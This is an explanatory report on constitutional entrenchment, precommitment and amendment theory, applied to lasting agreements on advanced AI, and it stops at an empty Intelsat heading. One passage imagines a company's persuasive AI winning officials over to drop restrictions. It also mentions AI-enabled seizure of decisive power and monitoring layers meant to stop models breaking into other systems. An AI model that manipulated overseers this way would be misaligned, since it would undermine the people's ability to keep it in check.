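# Constitutional entrenchment, precommitment and amendment as lessons for AI settlements

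## Constitutions, entrenchment and AI settlements: the basic ideas

Constitutional entrenchment is the practice of making some rules harder to change than ordinary laws. Constitution-makers have used it since the late eighteenth century, mainly to keep whoever holds power next from rewriting the rules of government in their own favour. Treaty-makers have their own devices for the same purpose. People who want lasting agreements about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face the same problem and can study how these earlier attempts turned out.

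Suppose several governments agree to share control of a powerful AI system, and a simple majority of them can change the terms. The agreement then lasts only until a majority prefers different terms. A government that gains the upper hand will look for that majority and first remove the terms that restrained it. If the drafters instead forbid any change, they block the power grab but also preserve their own mistakes, and people who write rules for a technology they only partly understand will make many. No voting rule can separate self-serving changes from wise ones. A two-thirds requirement, for example, blocks any change with 60 per cent support. Drafters can therefore only choose whether to run a greater risk of power grabs or of uncorrected mistakes.

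A constitution is the set of basic rules that creates a government's institutions, divides power among them and limits what they may do. The United States still governs itself under the one its founders wrote in 1787. A treaty is a binding agreement between states under international law, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Some treaties resemble constitutions in part. The United Nations Charter, for example, set up permanent institutions, and amendments to it take effect only after two thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, ratify them.

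An amendment is a change to a constitution made through the constitution's own procedure. The amendment rule is this procedure, including the majority it requires. Americans banned alcohol with the Eighteenth Amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban with the Twenty-first in 1933. Entrenchment is the extent to which the amendment rule is harder to satisfy than the rule for everyday decisions. An ordinary federal law in the United States needs a bare majority in each house of Congress and the president's signature, while an amendment normally needs two thirds of each house and then three quarters of the states. A supermajority is any required share of votes greater than a bare majority.

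Precommitment means limiting one's own later choices to prevent a foreseen mistake or temptation. It is a purpose, while entrenchment is a device, so either can occur without the other. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates so that no minister could cut them to win an election. Parliament could take this power back with an ordinary law, so Britain precommitted without entrenching anything. Drafters can also entrench a rule simply to constrain their opponents.

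Lock-in occurs when an institution or set of values becomes very unlikely ever to change. History offers only partial examples. Columbus returned from his first voyage in March 1493. Fifteen months later, Spain and Portugal divided the non-Christian world between them in the Treaty of Tordesillas, with little more to go on than reports of that voyage. The two crowns agreed to drop the dividing line in 1750, but Brazilians still speak Portuguese. An agreement's effects can outlast its terms by centuries, so letting later people repeal a bad clause may not make it harmless.

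### How rules hold and how they change

High voting thresholds are the most visible source of rigidity, and drafters control them directly. Courts and other guardians can also make a constitution harder to change. In 1973 the Supreme Court of India held that Parliament could not use its amending power to destroy the "basic structure" of the constitution, a limit that appears nowhere in the text. Habit and self-interest can keep a rule in place without any formal protection. Britain has no single constitutional document, and Parliament may change almost any rule by simple majority, yet no monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. A monarch who did so would probably fail to stop the bill and lose standing or powers as well. Political scientists call an agreement self-enforcing when each party prefers to keep it, given how the others will respond, with no outside enforcer.

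A constitution can change through formal amendment, reinterpretation or replacement. Reinterpretation changes how the text is applied without changing its words. In 1954, the US Supreme Court ruled segregated public schools unconstitutional under the same clause that it had read in 1896 as permitting segregated railway carriages. Replacement can bypass the existing amendment rules. The first American constitution, the Articles of Confederation, required the legislature of every state to agree to any alteration, which gave each of the thirteen states a veto. The drafters of 1787 avoided this requirement by writing a new constitution that would take effect among the ratifying states once nine had ratified it.

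The voting threshold for amendments doesn't by itself show how rigid an agreement will be in practice. The Articles of Confederation were about as rigid on paper as an agreement can be, yet they were in force for less than a decade. A drafter who makes amendment very hard may get stability, or may get judges who stretch the meaning of the text and politicians who replace it altogether.

### What an AI settlement might be

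In this report, an AI settlement is a lasting agreement among states, companies or citizens on who controls advanced AI and how to share its benefits and powers. Much of the discussion concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people. Nobody has concluded a settlement on that scale, and the candidates differ widely in form.

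The first is a treaty that limits development. Governments would agree not to build systems beyond some level of capability until they knew how to do so safely, and would let one another check compliance. Researchers have written full drafts of such treaties. They most resemble arms control agreements, and the main worry is also defection, where one party breaks the agreement for its own gain while the others keep it.

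Governments could instead build the technology together. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), a set of research notes from Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, models such a project on Intelsat, the international body that set up the first global network of communications satellites. The Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory, are more familiar comparisons, but Forethought's researchers expect the main uses of AGI, like those of satellites, to be commercial rather than military or scientific. Under "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would lead and make the day-to-day decisions, other member countries would have real influence over a few questions, and non-members would receive a broad share of the benefits. The argument for this lopsided design is that Washington might accept it, and its advocates think it would still carry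 much less catastrophic risk than a purely American project. The researchers describe the series as work in progress that they do not plan to take further at present.

One note in the series warns that if progress becomes fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone having decided that it should. It proposes that a coalition of democracies run the project under explicitly interim arrangements and credibly reassure outsiders about their sovereignty. Calling the arrangements interim, however, would not prevent them from becoming entrenched once the coalition's members held that much power.

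A settlement might also divide future resources, with the parties agreeing in advance who gets what from wealth or territory that AI opens up, including in outer space. An unflattering precedent is the 1494 Treaty of Tordesillas, in which Spain and Portugal divided newly discovered lands between themselves without consulting the people who lived there. Dividing territory in space would also conflict with the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which forbids states to claim the Moon or other celestial bodies as national territory.

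The smallest kind of settlement is the company charter, by which the founders of an AI developer bind its later managers and owners. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-minded project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. (AI companies also use the word "constitution" for documents that describe how a model should behave. Those can shape the future too, but they are instructions to a system, not agreements between parties.) A charter covers few people, but if its company ends up controlling the most capable systems, the clauses on who may appoint or dismiss the board could matter more than many treaties.

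Another Forethought note proposes that governments begin with a convention, triggered when AI crosses agreed capability thresholds. The United States would then pause frontier development (work on the most capable models) for one month and call other nations together to draft treaties. By comparison, the American convention of 1787 took about four months to draft a single document. According to the note's own summary, enforcement and the technical details might not work.

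### What exists in December 2026

The nearest thing to a settlement among companies is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's official term for AI in general. President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which now takes part as SpaceX, signed the two-page document, one page of which is signatures, on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, including making sure that they do not break into other systems. An internal team should check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor should check it independently. An independent committee of the board should oversee all of this and make sure the company fixes what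 the auditors find. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement, though the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to write the measures into law.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Trump compared the document to "a constitution" and called it "morally binding". The comparison has some merit, because the four layers divide power and set one body to check another, but it fails on entrenchment. Each company forms its own team, hires its own auditor and answers to its own board, and since the pledges are voluntary, any signatory can loosen them without anyone else's consent. Self-interest holds the accord together, because breaking a public promise would be embarrassing and Congress might act if the companies do not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Basu described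 Trump's adviser David Sacks as treating the job as done.

The original text had no deadlines, but the signatories agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company will form its internal team and hire its auditor by 31 December 2026, and will have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The wording on the board committee is softer, saying only that the companies "will aim" to have it meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, pointed out on 6 December that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

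The most formal process among states concerns lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, met in Geneva in November 2026. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. The conference instead agreed to "elaborate" an international instrument over the next two years. Its president, Julien Thoni, said in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Governments left open whether the instrument will be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported activists' complaints that Russia and the United States had blocked stronger language. Most governments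 favoured binding rules, but the parties decide by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. This protects each party from terms it dislikes, but it also lets the countries with the most to lose from a rule prevent its adoption.

China and the United States have agreed on less, though more quickly. In September 2026 they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to open a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen,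 2026) noted that neither side had explained how this would work. Without a way to check compliance, neither government can show that it is following the agreement or detect whether the other is violating it.

### How an AI settlement differs from a national constitution

Constitutional experience is the best large body of evidence on durable rules, but four differences limit what a drafter can take from it.

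The first difference between constitutions and AI settlements is the speed of change. Americans have amended their constitution 27 times in more than two centuries, and a delay of some years has usually been bearable. With AI, a definition or a safety threshold may be out of date before the parties finish ratifying it. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazil's ambassador Frederico Meyer said in Geneva, at talks that had just been extended to 2028. Slow amendment therefore does more harm to an AI settlement than to a constitution. Fast amendment is also risky, because the balance of power among the parties may shift just as quickly.

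AI settlements may also have very few parties. A national constitution governs millions of people, most of whom cannot easily leave, and it usually survives the defiance of a few. An AI settlement may collapse if one of six companies or one of two great powers withdraws. With six signatories, a two-thirds rule requires four votes, so any three can block a change. With two, any threshold above one half requires both to agree. Having few parties does make it easier for them to monitor one another.

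No higher authority can make states keep an agreement, or make a national government keep its own constitution. A citizen can still ask a court to strike down an unconstitutional law and expect officials to obey the ruling, whereas a state that thinks another has cheated has no comparable court or police to call on. Company charters are an exception because they are subject to national law, so a court can enforce them and a legislature can override them.

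The last and most serious difference is that an AI settlement might fail in a way that leaves nobody able to try again. Most constitutional mistakes have been reversible, even if slowly and after great harm. Prohibition, for example, was repealed after almost fourteen years. Constitution-makers learned much of what they know from texts that failed, because they had the chance to write new ones. With AI, one party could use the technology to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all the others, and would then have no reason to renegotiate. A bad agreement could also become nearly permanent, since some researchers argue that AGI would make such lock-in feasible.

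## Whether one generation may bind the next

If a bad agreement about AI could become nearly permanent, drafters need a good reason to write a lasting one. The usual argument draws on the story of Ulysses (Odysseus) in Homer's *Odyssey*. Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He survives the song because he has ordered his crew to tie him to the mast, plug their own ears with wax and ignore him if he begs for release.

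The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster opens the constitutional part of *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) with a passage from the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza. Spinoza wrote that kings who tell their judges to disregard any royal order that breaks the law are following Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. In 1871 the American senator John Potter Stockton called constitutions "the chains with which men bind themselves in their sane moments". A constitution that bound only its makers, as Stockton's phrase suggests, would wrong nobody, since people may surely bind themselves. But constitutions usually also bind people who had no part in making them.

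### Ulysses at the mast

Elster's *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) gives the best-known analysis of the story, and Rothwell's *Ulysses Rebound* (2025) goes through that analysis condition by condition. Elster was writing about weakness of will. Ulysses has himself tied to the mast because he knows he is weak. A perfectly rational sailor could listen to the Sirens and steer on, while one with no self-knowledge would never think of the rope.

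Precommitment, which Elster also called self-binding, has to be deliberate. A smoker can bind herself by refusing to buy another packet, but not by accidentally leaving her packet at home. Her act has to remove an option and be easier than resisting the temptation. It also has to work through something outside her own head, because someone who has broken five resolutions has little reason to trust a sixth.

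Ulysses is justified in having himself tied to the mast because his judgement is better before he hears the Sirens than while he is under their spell. He knows beforehand that he should not swim to the island, and the rope holds him to that decision. Since he binds only himself, he is not ruling over anyone else.

Elster applied the idea of precommitment to politics in a single paragraph. He thought that if voters could recall their representatives at any moment, policy would swing back and forth, so periodic elections might protect the electorate from its own impulsiveness. But he already had doubts, and he concluded in the same book that no generation has a legitimate right to bind the next, although every generation would like to bind its successors and stay free of its predecessors.

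### Elster's retreat

Elster later called the paragraph on elections a mistake and wrote that no electorate had ever done anything of the kind. In his self-critical essay *Ulises revisitado*, he credits his friend and mentor, the historian Jens Arup Seip, with helping to change his mind. Seip had remarked that in politics people never try to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too extreme, but probably closer to the truth than the idea that self-binding is the essence of constitution-making.

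His simplest example is the French constitution of 1791. In July 1789 Louis XVI massed troops around Versailles, where the constituent assembly was meeting, and in September he ordered another regiment to march on Paris. The assembly won the struggle that followed, and its constitution barred the king from bringing troops within about 59 kilometres of the legislature unless the legislature requested or permitted it. Louis could veto legislation but not the constitution itself, so the assembly was binding him rather than itself.

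Elster's other example is harder to spot. Suppose that 51 per cent of the drafters favour strong property rights and expect to be in the minority soon. They write those rights into the constitution by a simple majority and require a two-thirds majority to remove them. One faction has then bound another, though it can describe this as society restraining itself.

Elster also came to think that a society is too unlike a person for the analogy to work. One part of a person can plan on behalf of the whole, but a society has only separate groups, none with a natural claim to speak for the general interest. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin tried to overcome this difference by comparing citizens to members of a team, who share in its victories and defeats whether or not they contributed. The comparison describes how patriots feel, but it gives no reason to trust the drafters' judgment over that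 of later voters.

Finally, Elster doubted that constitutions can bind at all. An individual can hand his money or his keys to someone else, but a society has no outsider to rely on except bodies such as the International Monetary Fund, and even they can only make breaking a promise less attractive. Rothwell thinks Elster conceded too much here, and this seems right. In 1979 Elster had counted a smoker who tells his friends that he is quitting as someone who binds himself. He can still smoke, but his friends will make sarcastic comments if he does. Constitutions bind in the same way, by making a choice less attractive. So would any AI treaty, since no text can make it physically impossible to train a forbidden model.

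Groups do sometimes bind themselves. One of Elster's examples is the Hungarian assembly of 1989–90, which created a court strong enough to strike down parliament's laws. The companies that signed the White House accord also bound mainly themselves.

Seip's remark raises the standard of justification for binding others. Ulysses needs only a reason that satisfies himself, but drafters who bind other people owe them a reason they could accept. The remark does not show that binding others is wrong, since the French assembly had an excellent reason to keep the king's regiments at a distance.

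### Jefferson's nineteen years

Most of the people bound by a lasting constitution are born after its drafters sign it. Thomas Jefferson argued in a letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789 that one generation has no right to bind another. He believed that nobody had raised the question before, but Sloan (1993), in *The Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that much of the letter was commonplace at the time.

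Jefferson started from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and enjoy what it yields without owning it. He argued that a man's natural claim to his land ends when he dies, so he cannot burden it with debts forever. If he could, he might spend several generations' income in one lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead. The same limit applies to a generation, because it is only the sum of its members.

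Jefferson worked out how long a generation may bind itself by first imagining that all its members were born on the same day, came of age together at 21 and died together 34 years later. At 21 they could take on obligations for 34 years, and at 54 for only one. Because real populations lose and gain members every day, he then set an obligation to end when half of the adults alive at its signing would be dead.

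Jefferson took his numbers from a table by the French naturalist Buffon, which gave the ages at which 23,994 people had died. A society with 23,994 births a year and the same pattern of deaths would have 617,703 members, of whom 348,417 would be over 21. Half of those adults, about 174,000, would be dead after 18 years and 8 months, which Jefferson rounded to 19 years. He concluded that every constitution and every law naturally expires after 19 years, and that anyone who enforces it for longer acts by force and not by right. He also proposed 19-year copyrights, partly to get Americans used to the number.

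He argued that the power to repeal laws would leave later people as free as automatic expiry would only if a majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, the people cannot assemble, their representation is unequal, factions capture the legislature and bribery corrupts it. Defenders of a law that stands until it is repealed therefore have a large advantage over its opponents, even where a bare majority can repeal it.

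Madison replied on 4 February 1790, calling the idea a great one but doubting that it was fully compatible with "the course of human affairs". *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (Conner 2025) reprints most of his objections. Madison argued that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each revision would stir up factions that might otherwise never have formed. If the government needed a fresh vote to survive each deadline, it might also lapse by accident. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would expire with them, and those who wanted the old distribution of property back would fight those who wanted a new one.

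Madison's reply on debt is the best argument in the exchange. He said the living have a natural title only to the earth in its natural state. The dead improved it, and whoever enjoys the improvements takes on the obligations that come with them. A debt that paid for driving off an invader benefits people not yet born, and 19 years may be too short to repay it. Madison required only that the burdens passed down not exceed the benefits. Drafters of an AI settlement could use the same test. A treaty that delays AGI by ten years would deprive later people of whatever cures and wealth it might have brought them sooner, but could lower their risk of a catastrophe. If the reduction in risk outweighs the loss, the treaty treats them fairly even though nobody asked them.

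Madison also relied on tacit assent, the idea that people accept a standing law if they do not object to it. Without it, he argued, even majority rule would collapse, because each person who came of age would first have to agree expressly to accept majority decisions. This argument is weaker, because silence is good evidence of consent only where an objection could achieve something. The harder a rule is to change, the less anyone can infer from people's silence about it. Jefferson was right that laws are hard to repeal, though whether legislated expiry dates work any better is a practical question.

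Jefferson wrote to the English reformer John Cartwright in June 1824 that a new majority may change its predecessors' laws and institutions as it pleases, except for "the inherent and unalienable rights of man." He left later generations to argue about which rights those are and who should decide.

### Holmes and Waldron on rules for deciding

In *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988), the political theorist Stephen Holmes defended binding later generations without assuming that drafters are wiser than their successors. He argued that people cannot decide anything together until they have settled how to decide. Suppose twelve governments jointly own an AI system and must choose whether to let it run their power grids. If they have never agreed that seven votes are enough, the five that lose will dispute the result. Drafters who fix the procedure and protect it from easy revision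 enable later generations to make joint decisions that they otherwise could not.

Holmes therefore rejected the picture of sober drafters and drunken voters. Consani (2015), in *Constitutional precommitment and collective autonomy*, compares Holmes's model to putting an alarm clock across the room, so that its owner has to get out of bed to turn it off. In this model, people give up some choices to get what they want elsewhere. Holmes also described constitutional limits as serving future aims that the drafters do not yet know.

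Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, attacked this defence in *Law and Disagreement* (1999). Kis sets out Waldron's objections in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited* (2009). Waldron argued that settling a procedure is not precommitment. Ulysses ruled out a particular act, swimming to the island, whereas a group that adopts majority voting does not rule out any particular decision, because whatever wins the vote is valid. Holmes's argument may therefore justify voting rules, but drafters cannot use it to defend clauses that remove certain outcomes from the vote.

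Waldron thought that entrenched rights clauses shut down reasonable disagreement. People disagree about rights even when they are thinking clearly, and they go on disagreeing. If a majority today disagrees with the drafters about free speech, there is no reason to treat the drafters' view as the society's true will. Judges also have to use their own judgement to interpret abstract phrases, whereas Ulysses's crew had a clear order to follow. Waldron thought a compulsory delay before the vote would be enough to deal with real outbreaks of panic.

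Waldron's alternative, in *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, begins with "the right of rights", the right to take part in making the laws. He argues that when people disagree but need a common decision, each should have an equal part in making it. He adds that judges with the power to overrule legislatures have done harm as well as good. Between 1885 and 1930, American courts struck down some 150 laws on labour relations and working conditions.

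Waldron is right that Holmes's argument covers rules for making decisions and little else. It shows that later generations need some such rules, but not that they must keep the ones they inherit. Waldron also has the stronger argument on disputed questions of policy and rights, as long as the losers can campaign and vote again.

His position is much weaker when a decision would end that opportunity. Consani objects that if everything is open to a vote, Waldron must accept as democratic a majority decision to strip a minority of its rights. A vote to cancel all future elections is an even harder case, because it would exclude later people, who have the same claim as the present majority to take part on equal terms. A delay gives the majority time to reconsider but does not protect later people if the majority goes ahead.

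János Kis, a Hungarian philosopher, argues that drafters can bind people without claiming to know better than they do, as long as they can show that one procedure is more likely than another to produce good decisions. His example is representative government. One voter among millions has almost no chance of deciding a referendum, and so has little reason to study the issue. A member of parliament has time to study it, paid advisers and a vote that may affect the result. People who disagree about every issue can still see this advantage and bind themselves to the better procedure.

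### When later people know more

Ulysses judges better before he meets the Sirens than while he listens to them, but with AI, people may judge better later. Drafters in the 2020s do not know how AGI will behave, which of its uses will prove most dangerous or whether AI systems can suffer. People who live with the technology may know all of this, and may have AI to help them reason about it. If the drafters' terms still bound them, they would be held to decisions made with less knowledge than they have. This could happen within a single generation. Jefferson thought a law could last 19 years, but the signatories of an AI treaty might find their own terms foolish after three.

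This reversal defeats the claim that drafters judge better than their successors, and with it the case for fixing answers to questions that people are only beginning to understand. A permanent cap on the computing power used to train a model might become useless once developers could get the same capability from a tenth as much. A permanent rule that AI systems are property, or that they are citizens, would settle a moral question before anyone had the evidence.

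Yet drafters can't release people from the terms just because they claim to know better. In Homer's version, the Sirens promise Ulysses that he will sail home wiser, so under their spell he would make the same claim as a man who really had become wiser. Similarly, officials won over by a company's persuasive AI might sincerely report that they had outgrown the old restrictions. The drafters' ignorance is a reason to let later people change the terms, but only through a procedure that no interested party controls.

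Temptation remains a good reason for binding future decision-makers, because knowing more does not make anyone less self-interested. Suppose two governments with roughly equal AI programmes agree that neither will use AGI to disarm the other. Five years later, one is well ahead. It understands the technology far better than the drafters did, but it also has far more to gain by breaking the agreement, and it may use its new knowledge mainly to work out how to win.

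Elster's objections apply less strongly to a bargain of this kind. Each government wanted to bind the other, as Seip would expect, but accepted the same restriction in return. They may also have found it easier to agree before they knew who would lead. Unlike a single society, each also has an outsider to hold it to the bargain, at least until one gains a decisive strategic advantage. Their future citizens have still not agreed to it, so the bargain would also have to pass Madison's test of burdens and benefits.

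The risk of panic justifies less entrenchment. Even a society that has learned a great deal over a decade can make a terrible decision in a week. After an AI-assisted attack on hospitals, for example, a frightened legislature might put every large data centre under one ministry. A rule requiring a second vote a month later would only make later people decide twice, so it would not presume that the drafters were wiser. The rule would do harm if the attack called for action within days. Like Waldron's delay, it would protect later people only if they calmed down before the second vote or could still take power back from the ministry afterwards.

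The case for guarding against a seizure of power grows stronger if later generations are wiser, because they then lose more when somebody else decides for them. A rule that stops any one party from taking sole control of the most capable AI systems preserves later generations' ability to act on what they have learned.

A later generation might rightly conclude that a single authority should control AI, and the rule would then delay a good change. But people who share power can usually concentrate it later, and may be unable to get it back once they have handed it over. That is a reason to keep power divided unless the division is likely to cause a disaster, for instance because rival projects are racing to deploy unsafe systems. In that case, waiting could also do irreversible harm.

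Kis's approach fits the reversed problem well, because it binds later people to a way of deciding and leaves the decisions to them. But AI could weaken his own example. Representatives have an advantage over ordinary voters partly because getting good information takes time and money. If every citizen had an expert adviser for almost no money or effort, part of that advantage would disappear, though a single vote would still count for little and many people might not bother to ask. Drafters should therefore expect their procedures to become outdated too. For example, six signatories might let any four of them change the voting rule, but make it much harder to adopt a rule that lets one member decide alone.

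## What to settle now and what to leave for later

Drafters who expect their own terms to go out of date could write fewer of them. Waiting would let them learn more about AI and give people time to reconsider their values. Someone who now believes that the resources of space should go to whoever reaches them first may believe something else after ten years of argument. If nobody has written the earlier view into a treaty, changing course is easy.

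Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes an important exception for bargains that are possible only while the parties do not know how things will turn out. A homeowner can insure against lightning before it strikes but not afterwards. Similarly, two rival powers might agree to share what AGI brings while either could still come out ahead, but once one has won, it has little reason to share.

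### Sharing before anyone has won

In the paper's main example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources. Both expect one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and both think the odds are even. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will keep 1. They could instead agree now to take 5,000 each.

The gamble also yields about 5,000 units on average, so the deal helps only parties that dislike risk. Forethought assumes that both powers value every tenfold increase equally, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Their utility (the value they place on an outcome) is the base-10 logarithm of the units they hold. Winning is worth 4, because 10,000 is 10 to the power of 4, and losing is worth 0. At even odds the gamble is worth 2, the same as holding 100 units for certain, while an equal split gives each power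 fifty times that amount.

Whether a power prefers an equal split to a race depends on its odds of winning. A power that expects to win with probability *p* values the gamble at 4*p*, so it will accept any guaranteed amount above 10 to the power of 4*p*. The utility of 5,000 units is about 3.7, which equals 4*p* when *p* is about 0.92. A power more confident than that would rather race than take half. The same limit applies to its rival, so an equal split suits both only when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range they can still agree, but only on an unequal split.

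| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader will accept | Least the rival will accept | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Waiting reduces the expected amount left to bargain over, even when nobody knows whom the news will favour. Suppose the odds are even today and next year's research results will move them to 90–10 in one direction or the other. The amount will fall from 9,800 units to 6,016 either way. Forethought proves that the expected amount falls from any starting odds. If one power already leads, news might bring the odds closer to even or push them further apart, but the second change would reduce the amount by more than the first would increase it.

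Real governments might not fit these assumptions. A government that simply wants as many units as possible gains nothing from the deal, since it values half of the total no more than an even chance of all of it. If the loser could count on keeping 100 units instead of 1, an equal split would suit both sides only if each had between about a 15 and an 85 per cent chance of winning. The two powers must also roughly agree on the odds. If each puts its own chance at 95 per cent, each will hold out for at least 6,310 of the 10,000 units, and no division can satisfy both. This is a serious obstacle, because rivals have often gone to war with each expecting to win. The winner would also have to keep its promise after it had stopped needing the loser's cooperation. Forethought's suggestions for this problem include AI systems that enforce the terms even against the government that built them.

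Forethought thinks the rest of the world should welcome a deal too. A single autocrat in control of everything could impose one set of values and leave people nowhere else to go, whereas two powers would allow some comparison and trade between different ways of living. OscarD, commenting on Forethought and finm's (2026) summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that two powers could also threaten each other, fight and waste resources in competition. OscarD would prefer them to build one superintelligence together, with some influence for each. That would avoid a permanent standoff, but it would still require the two powers to agree to share power early, before either had won.

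Individuals could also make early bargains. Suppose Annie and Bob will each own 100 units if the economy booms and 10 if it does not, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Annie does not mind risk, but Bob does. Bob promises Annie 30 units in a boom, and she promises him 8 otherwise. Annie's average holding rises from 55 units to 66, while Bob's falls to 44. Bob is still better off by the logarithmic measure because he now has 18 units in the bad case instead of 10. People might also bet on moral questions. Someone who cares about doing good only if moral truths exist could arrange to be richer if a trusted AI arbiter later concludes that they do.

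### Signing too early

People who sign an agreement now may later see that they reasoned badly. That is a more serious worry than the agreement looking like a bad deal in hindsight, as every insurance contract does to somebody. Forethought compares such people to children, whom most societies forbid to take on debt or sign long-term employment contracts because they do not fully grasp what they are giving up. An adult today might sell a claim on future resources because she already has enough to live on, and later discover what she could have done with it. If AI has taken over most paid work by then, she cannot earn it back.

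Some people will also understand the stakes much sooner than others. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with enormous fortunes.

One of several safeguards Forethought proposes is a test that people must pass before signing, to show that they understand what they are giving up. This might protect individuals, if people could agree on a pass mark. It would do little for a treaty, because no examiner can stop a head of government from signing, and the citizens who will live under the treaty do not take the test.

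Another safeguard is a clause that voids a deal if a later judge, perhaps an AI model that the parties choose in advance, finds it foolish given what they could have known at the time. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or by mistake, but not for poor judgement alone. A broader rule would help those who signed foolishly, but it would also tempt everyone who had merely been unlucky to use it. In a deal between two powers, the side that came out ahead would be the one asking to cancel, so the clause could free the party that the deal was supposed to bind.

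A cap on what anyone can stake looks more useful. Forethought mentions 10 per cent of a person's eventual claim as a possible limit, which would keep the worst mistakes survivable. The idea also works well for the two powers. Suppose they agree only that the winner will give the loser a tenth of the 10,000 units. Each then has even odds of getting 9,000 or about 1,000, and with logarithmic utility that gamble is worth the same as getting about 3,000 units for certain. If they promised only 1 per cent, the gamble would be worth about 1,000, compared with 100 without a deal. Most of the value therefore comes from saving the loser from ruin. The parties can guarantee a modest minimum now and leave the rest of the division open, and a small promise will be easier for the winner to keep.

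### Tools for deciding later

A partial settlement fixes some terms and leaves others open, so it needs rules on who will fill the gaps and how. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a 2019 report Cullen O'Keefe wrote as a law student at Harvard, collects tools that lawyers already use for this. It covers agreements that are made before advanced AI is developed and must still work afterward.

O'Keefe separates three kinds of ignorance. Someone tossing a coin knows the possible results but not which one will come up. Someone rolling a die with an unknown number of sides does not even know whether a seven is possible. A traveller may know for certain that she is going to Uzbekistan but have no idea what it is like. Drafters can write a clause for each result of a coin toss, but not for every side of an unknown die. O'Keefe therefore advises parties to agree now to be bound by certain later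 decisions, and to set the standards for those decisions in advance.

The simplest of his five tools is an option, which keeps an offer open. A landowner might offer to sell a plot for $5,000 and, for $100, promise to keep the offer open for thirty days. A country could similarly pay for the right to join an AGI project on stated terms within ten years, and decide after seeing what the project produced. But the terms would already be fixed, so the country could only choose whether to accept them.

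Contract law also releases people when an event destroys a basic assumption of their agreement. A builder repairing a grain elevator need not finish if the elevator burns down through no fault of his. But the standard is strict. A shipper who promised to carry wheat from Texas to Iran must still deliver it if the Suez Canal closes and the voyage grows from 10,000 miles to 13,000. Treaty law has a similar doctrine, *rebus sic stantibus* ("things thus standing"), but according to a legal scholar whom O'Keefe quotes, no state had ever won a court case with it. Drafters of an AI treaty who want a way out when circumstances change should write one into the treaty.

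Drafters can also use a broad standard where they cannot yet write a precise rule. In 1989 an American appeals court upheld a promise to market books with "due professional skill", because publishing had recognisable professional standards. In 1981 another court had refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on a new contract, because it had nothing to measure those efforts against. A duty to run AGI "safely" would be closer to the "best efforts" promise until developers have settled practices that a judge could look up. Drafters could improve it by naming the body whose safety standards will count in future.

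Renegotiation clauses require the parties to talk again when some event occurs. For example, a 1994 model contract for oil exploration in Qatar requires them to restore the deal's "economic equilibrium" if new laws upset the contractor's finances. But some arbitrators have held that a duty to negotiate doesn't oblige the parties to agree, so the contract also has to specify what happens if talks fail.

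O'Keefe's last tool is to let an outsider decide. Parties can send a technical question to an expert or a legal one to arbitrators, or they can appoint a dispute board at the start of a project, so that its members already know the work when a dispute arises. This suits questions such as whether a new training method counts as a breach, but it suits an attempt at domination less well, since the strongest party might ignore the ruling.

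The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt, in another reply to Forethought and finm, suggested leaving nearly everything to people in the future. If the parties trust a future judge to cancel a bad deal, they could write down only general principles of exchange and let wiser people work out fair terms. This would avoid many foolish clauses. But a principle of fairness protects the loser less than a promise of 1,000 units does, because the winner may have the most influence over who interprets it. The value of such a principle depends on what else the parties fix with it, as two agreements from the last century show.

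### Intelsat, 1964 to 1973

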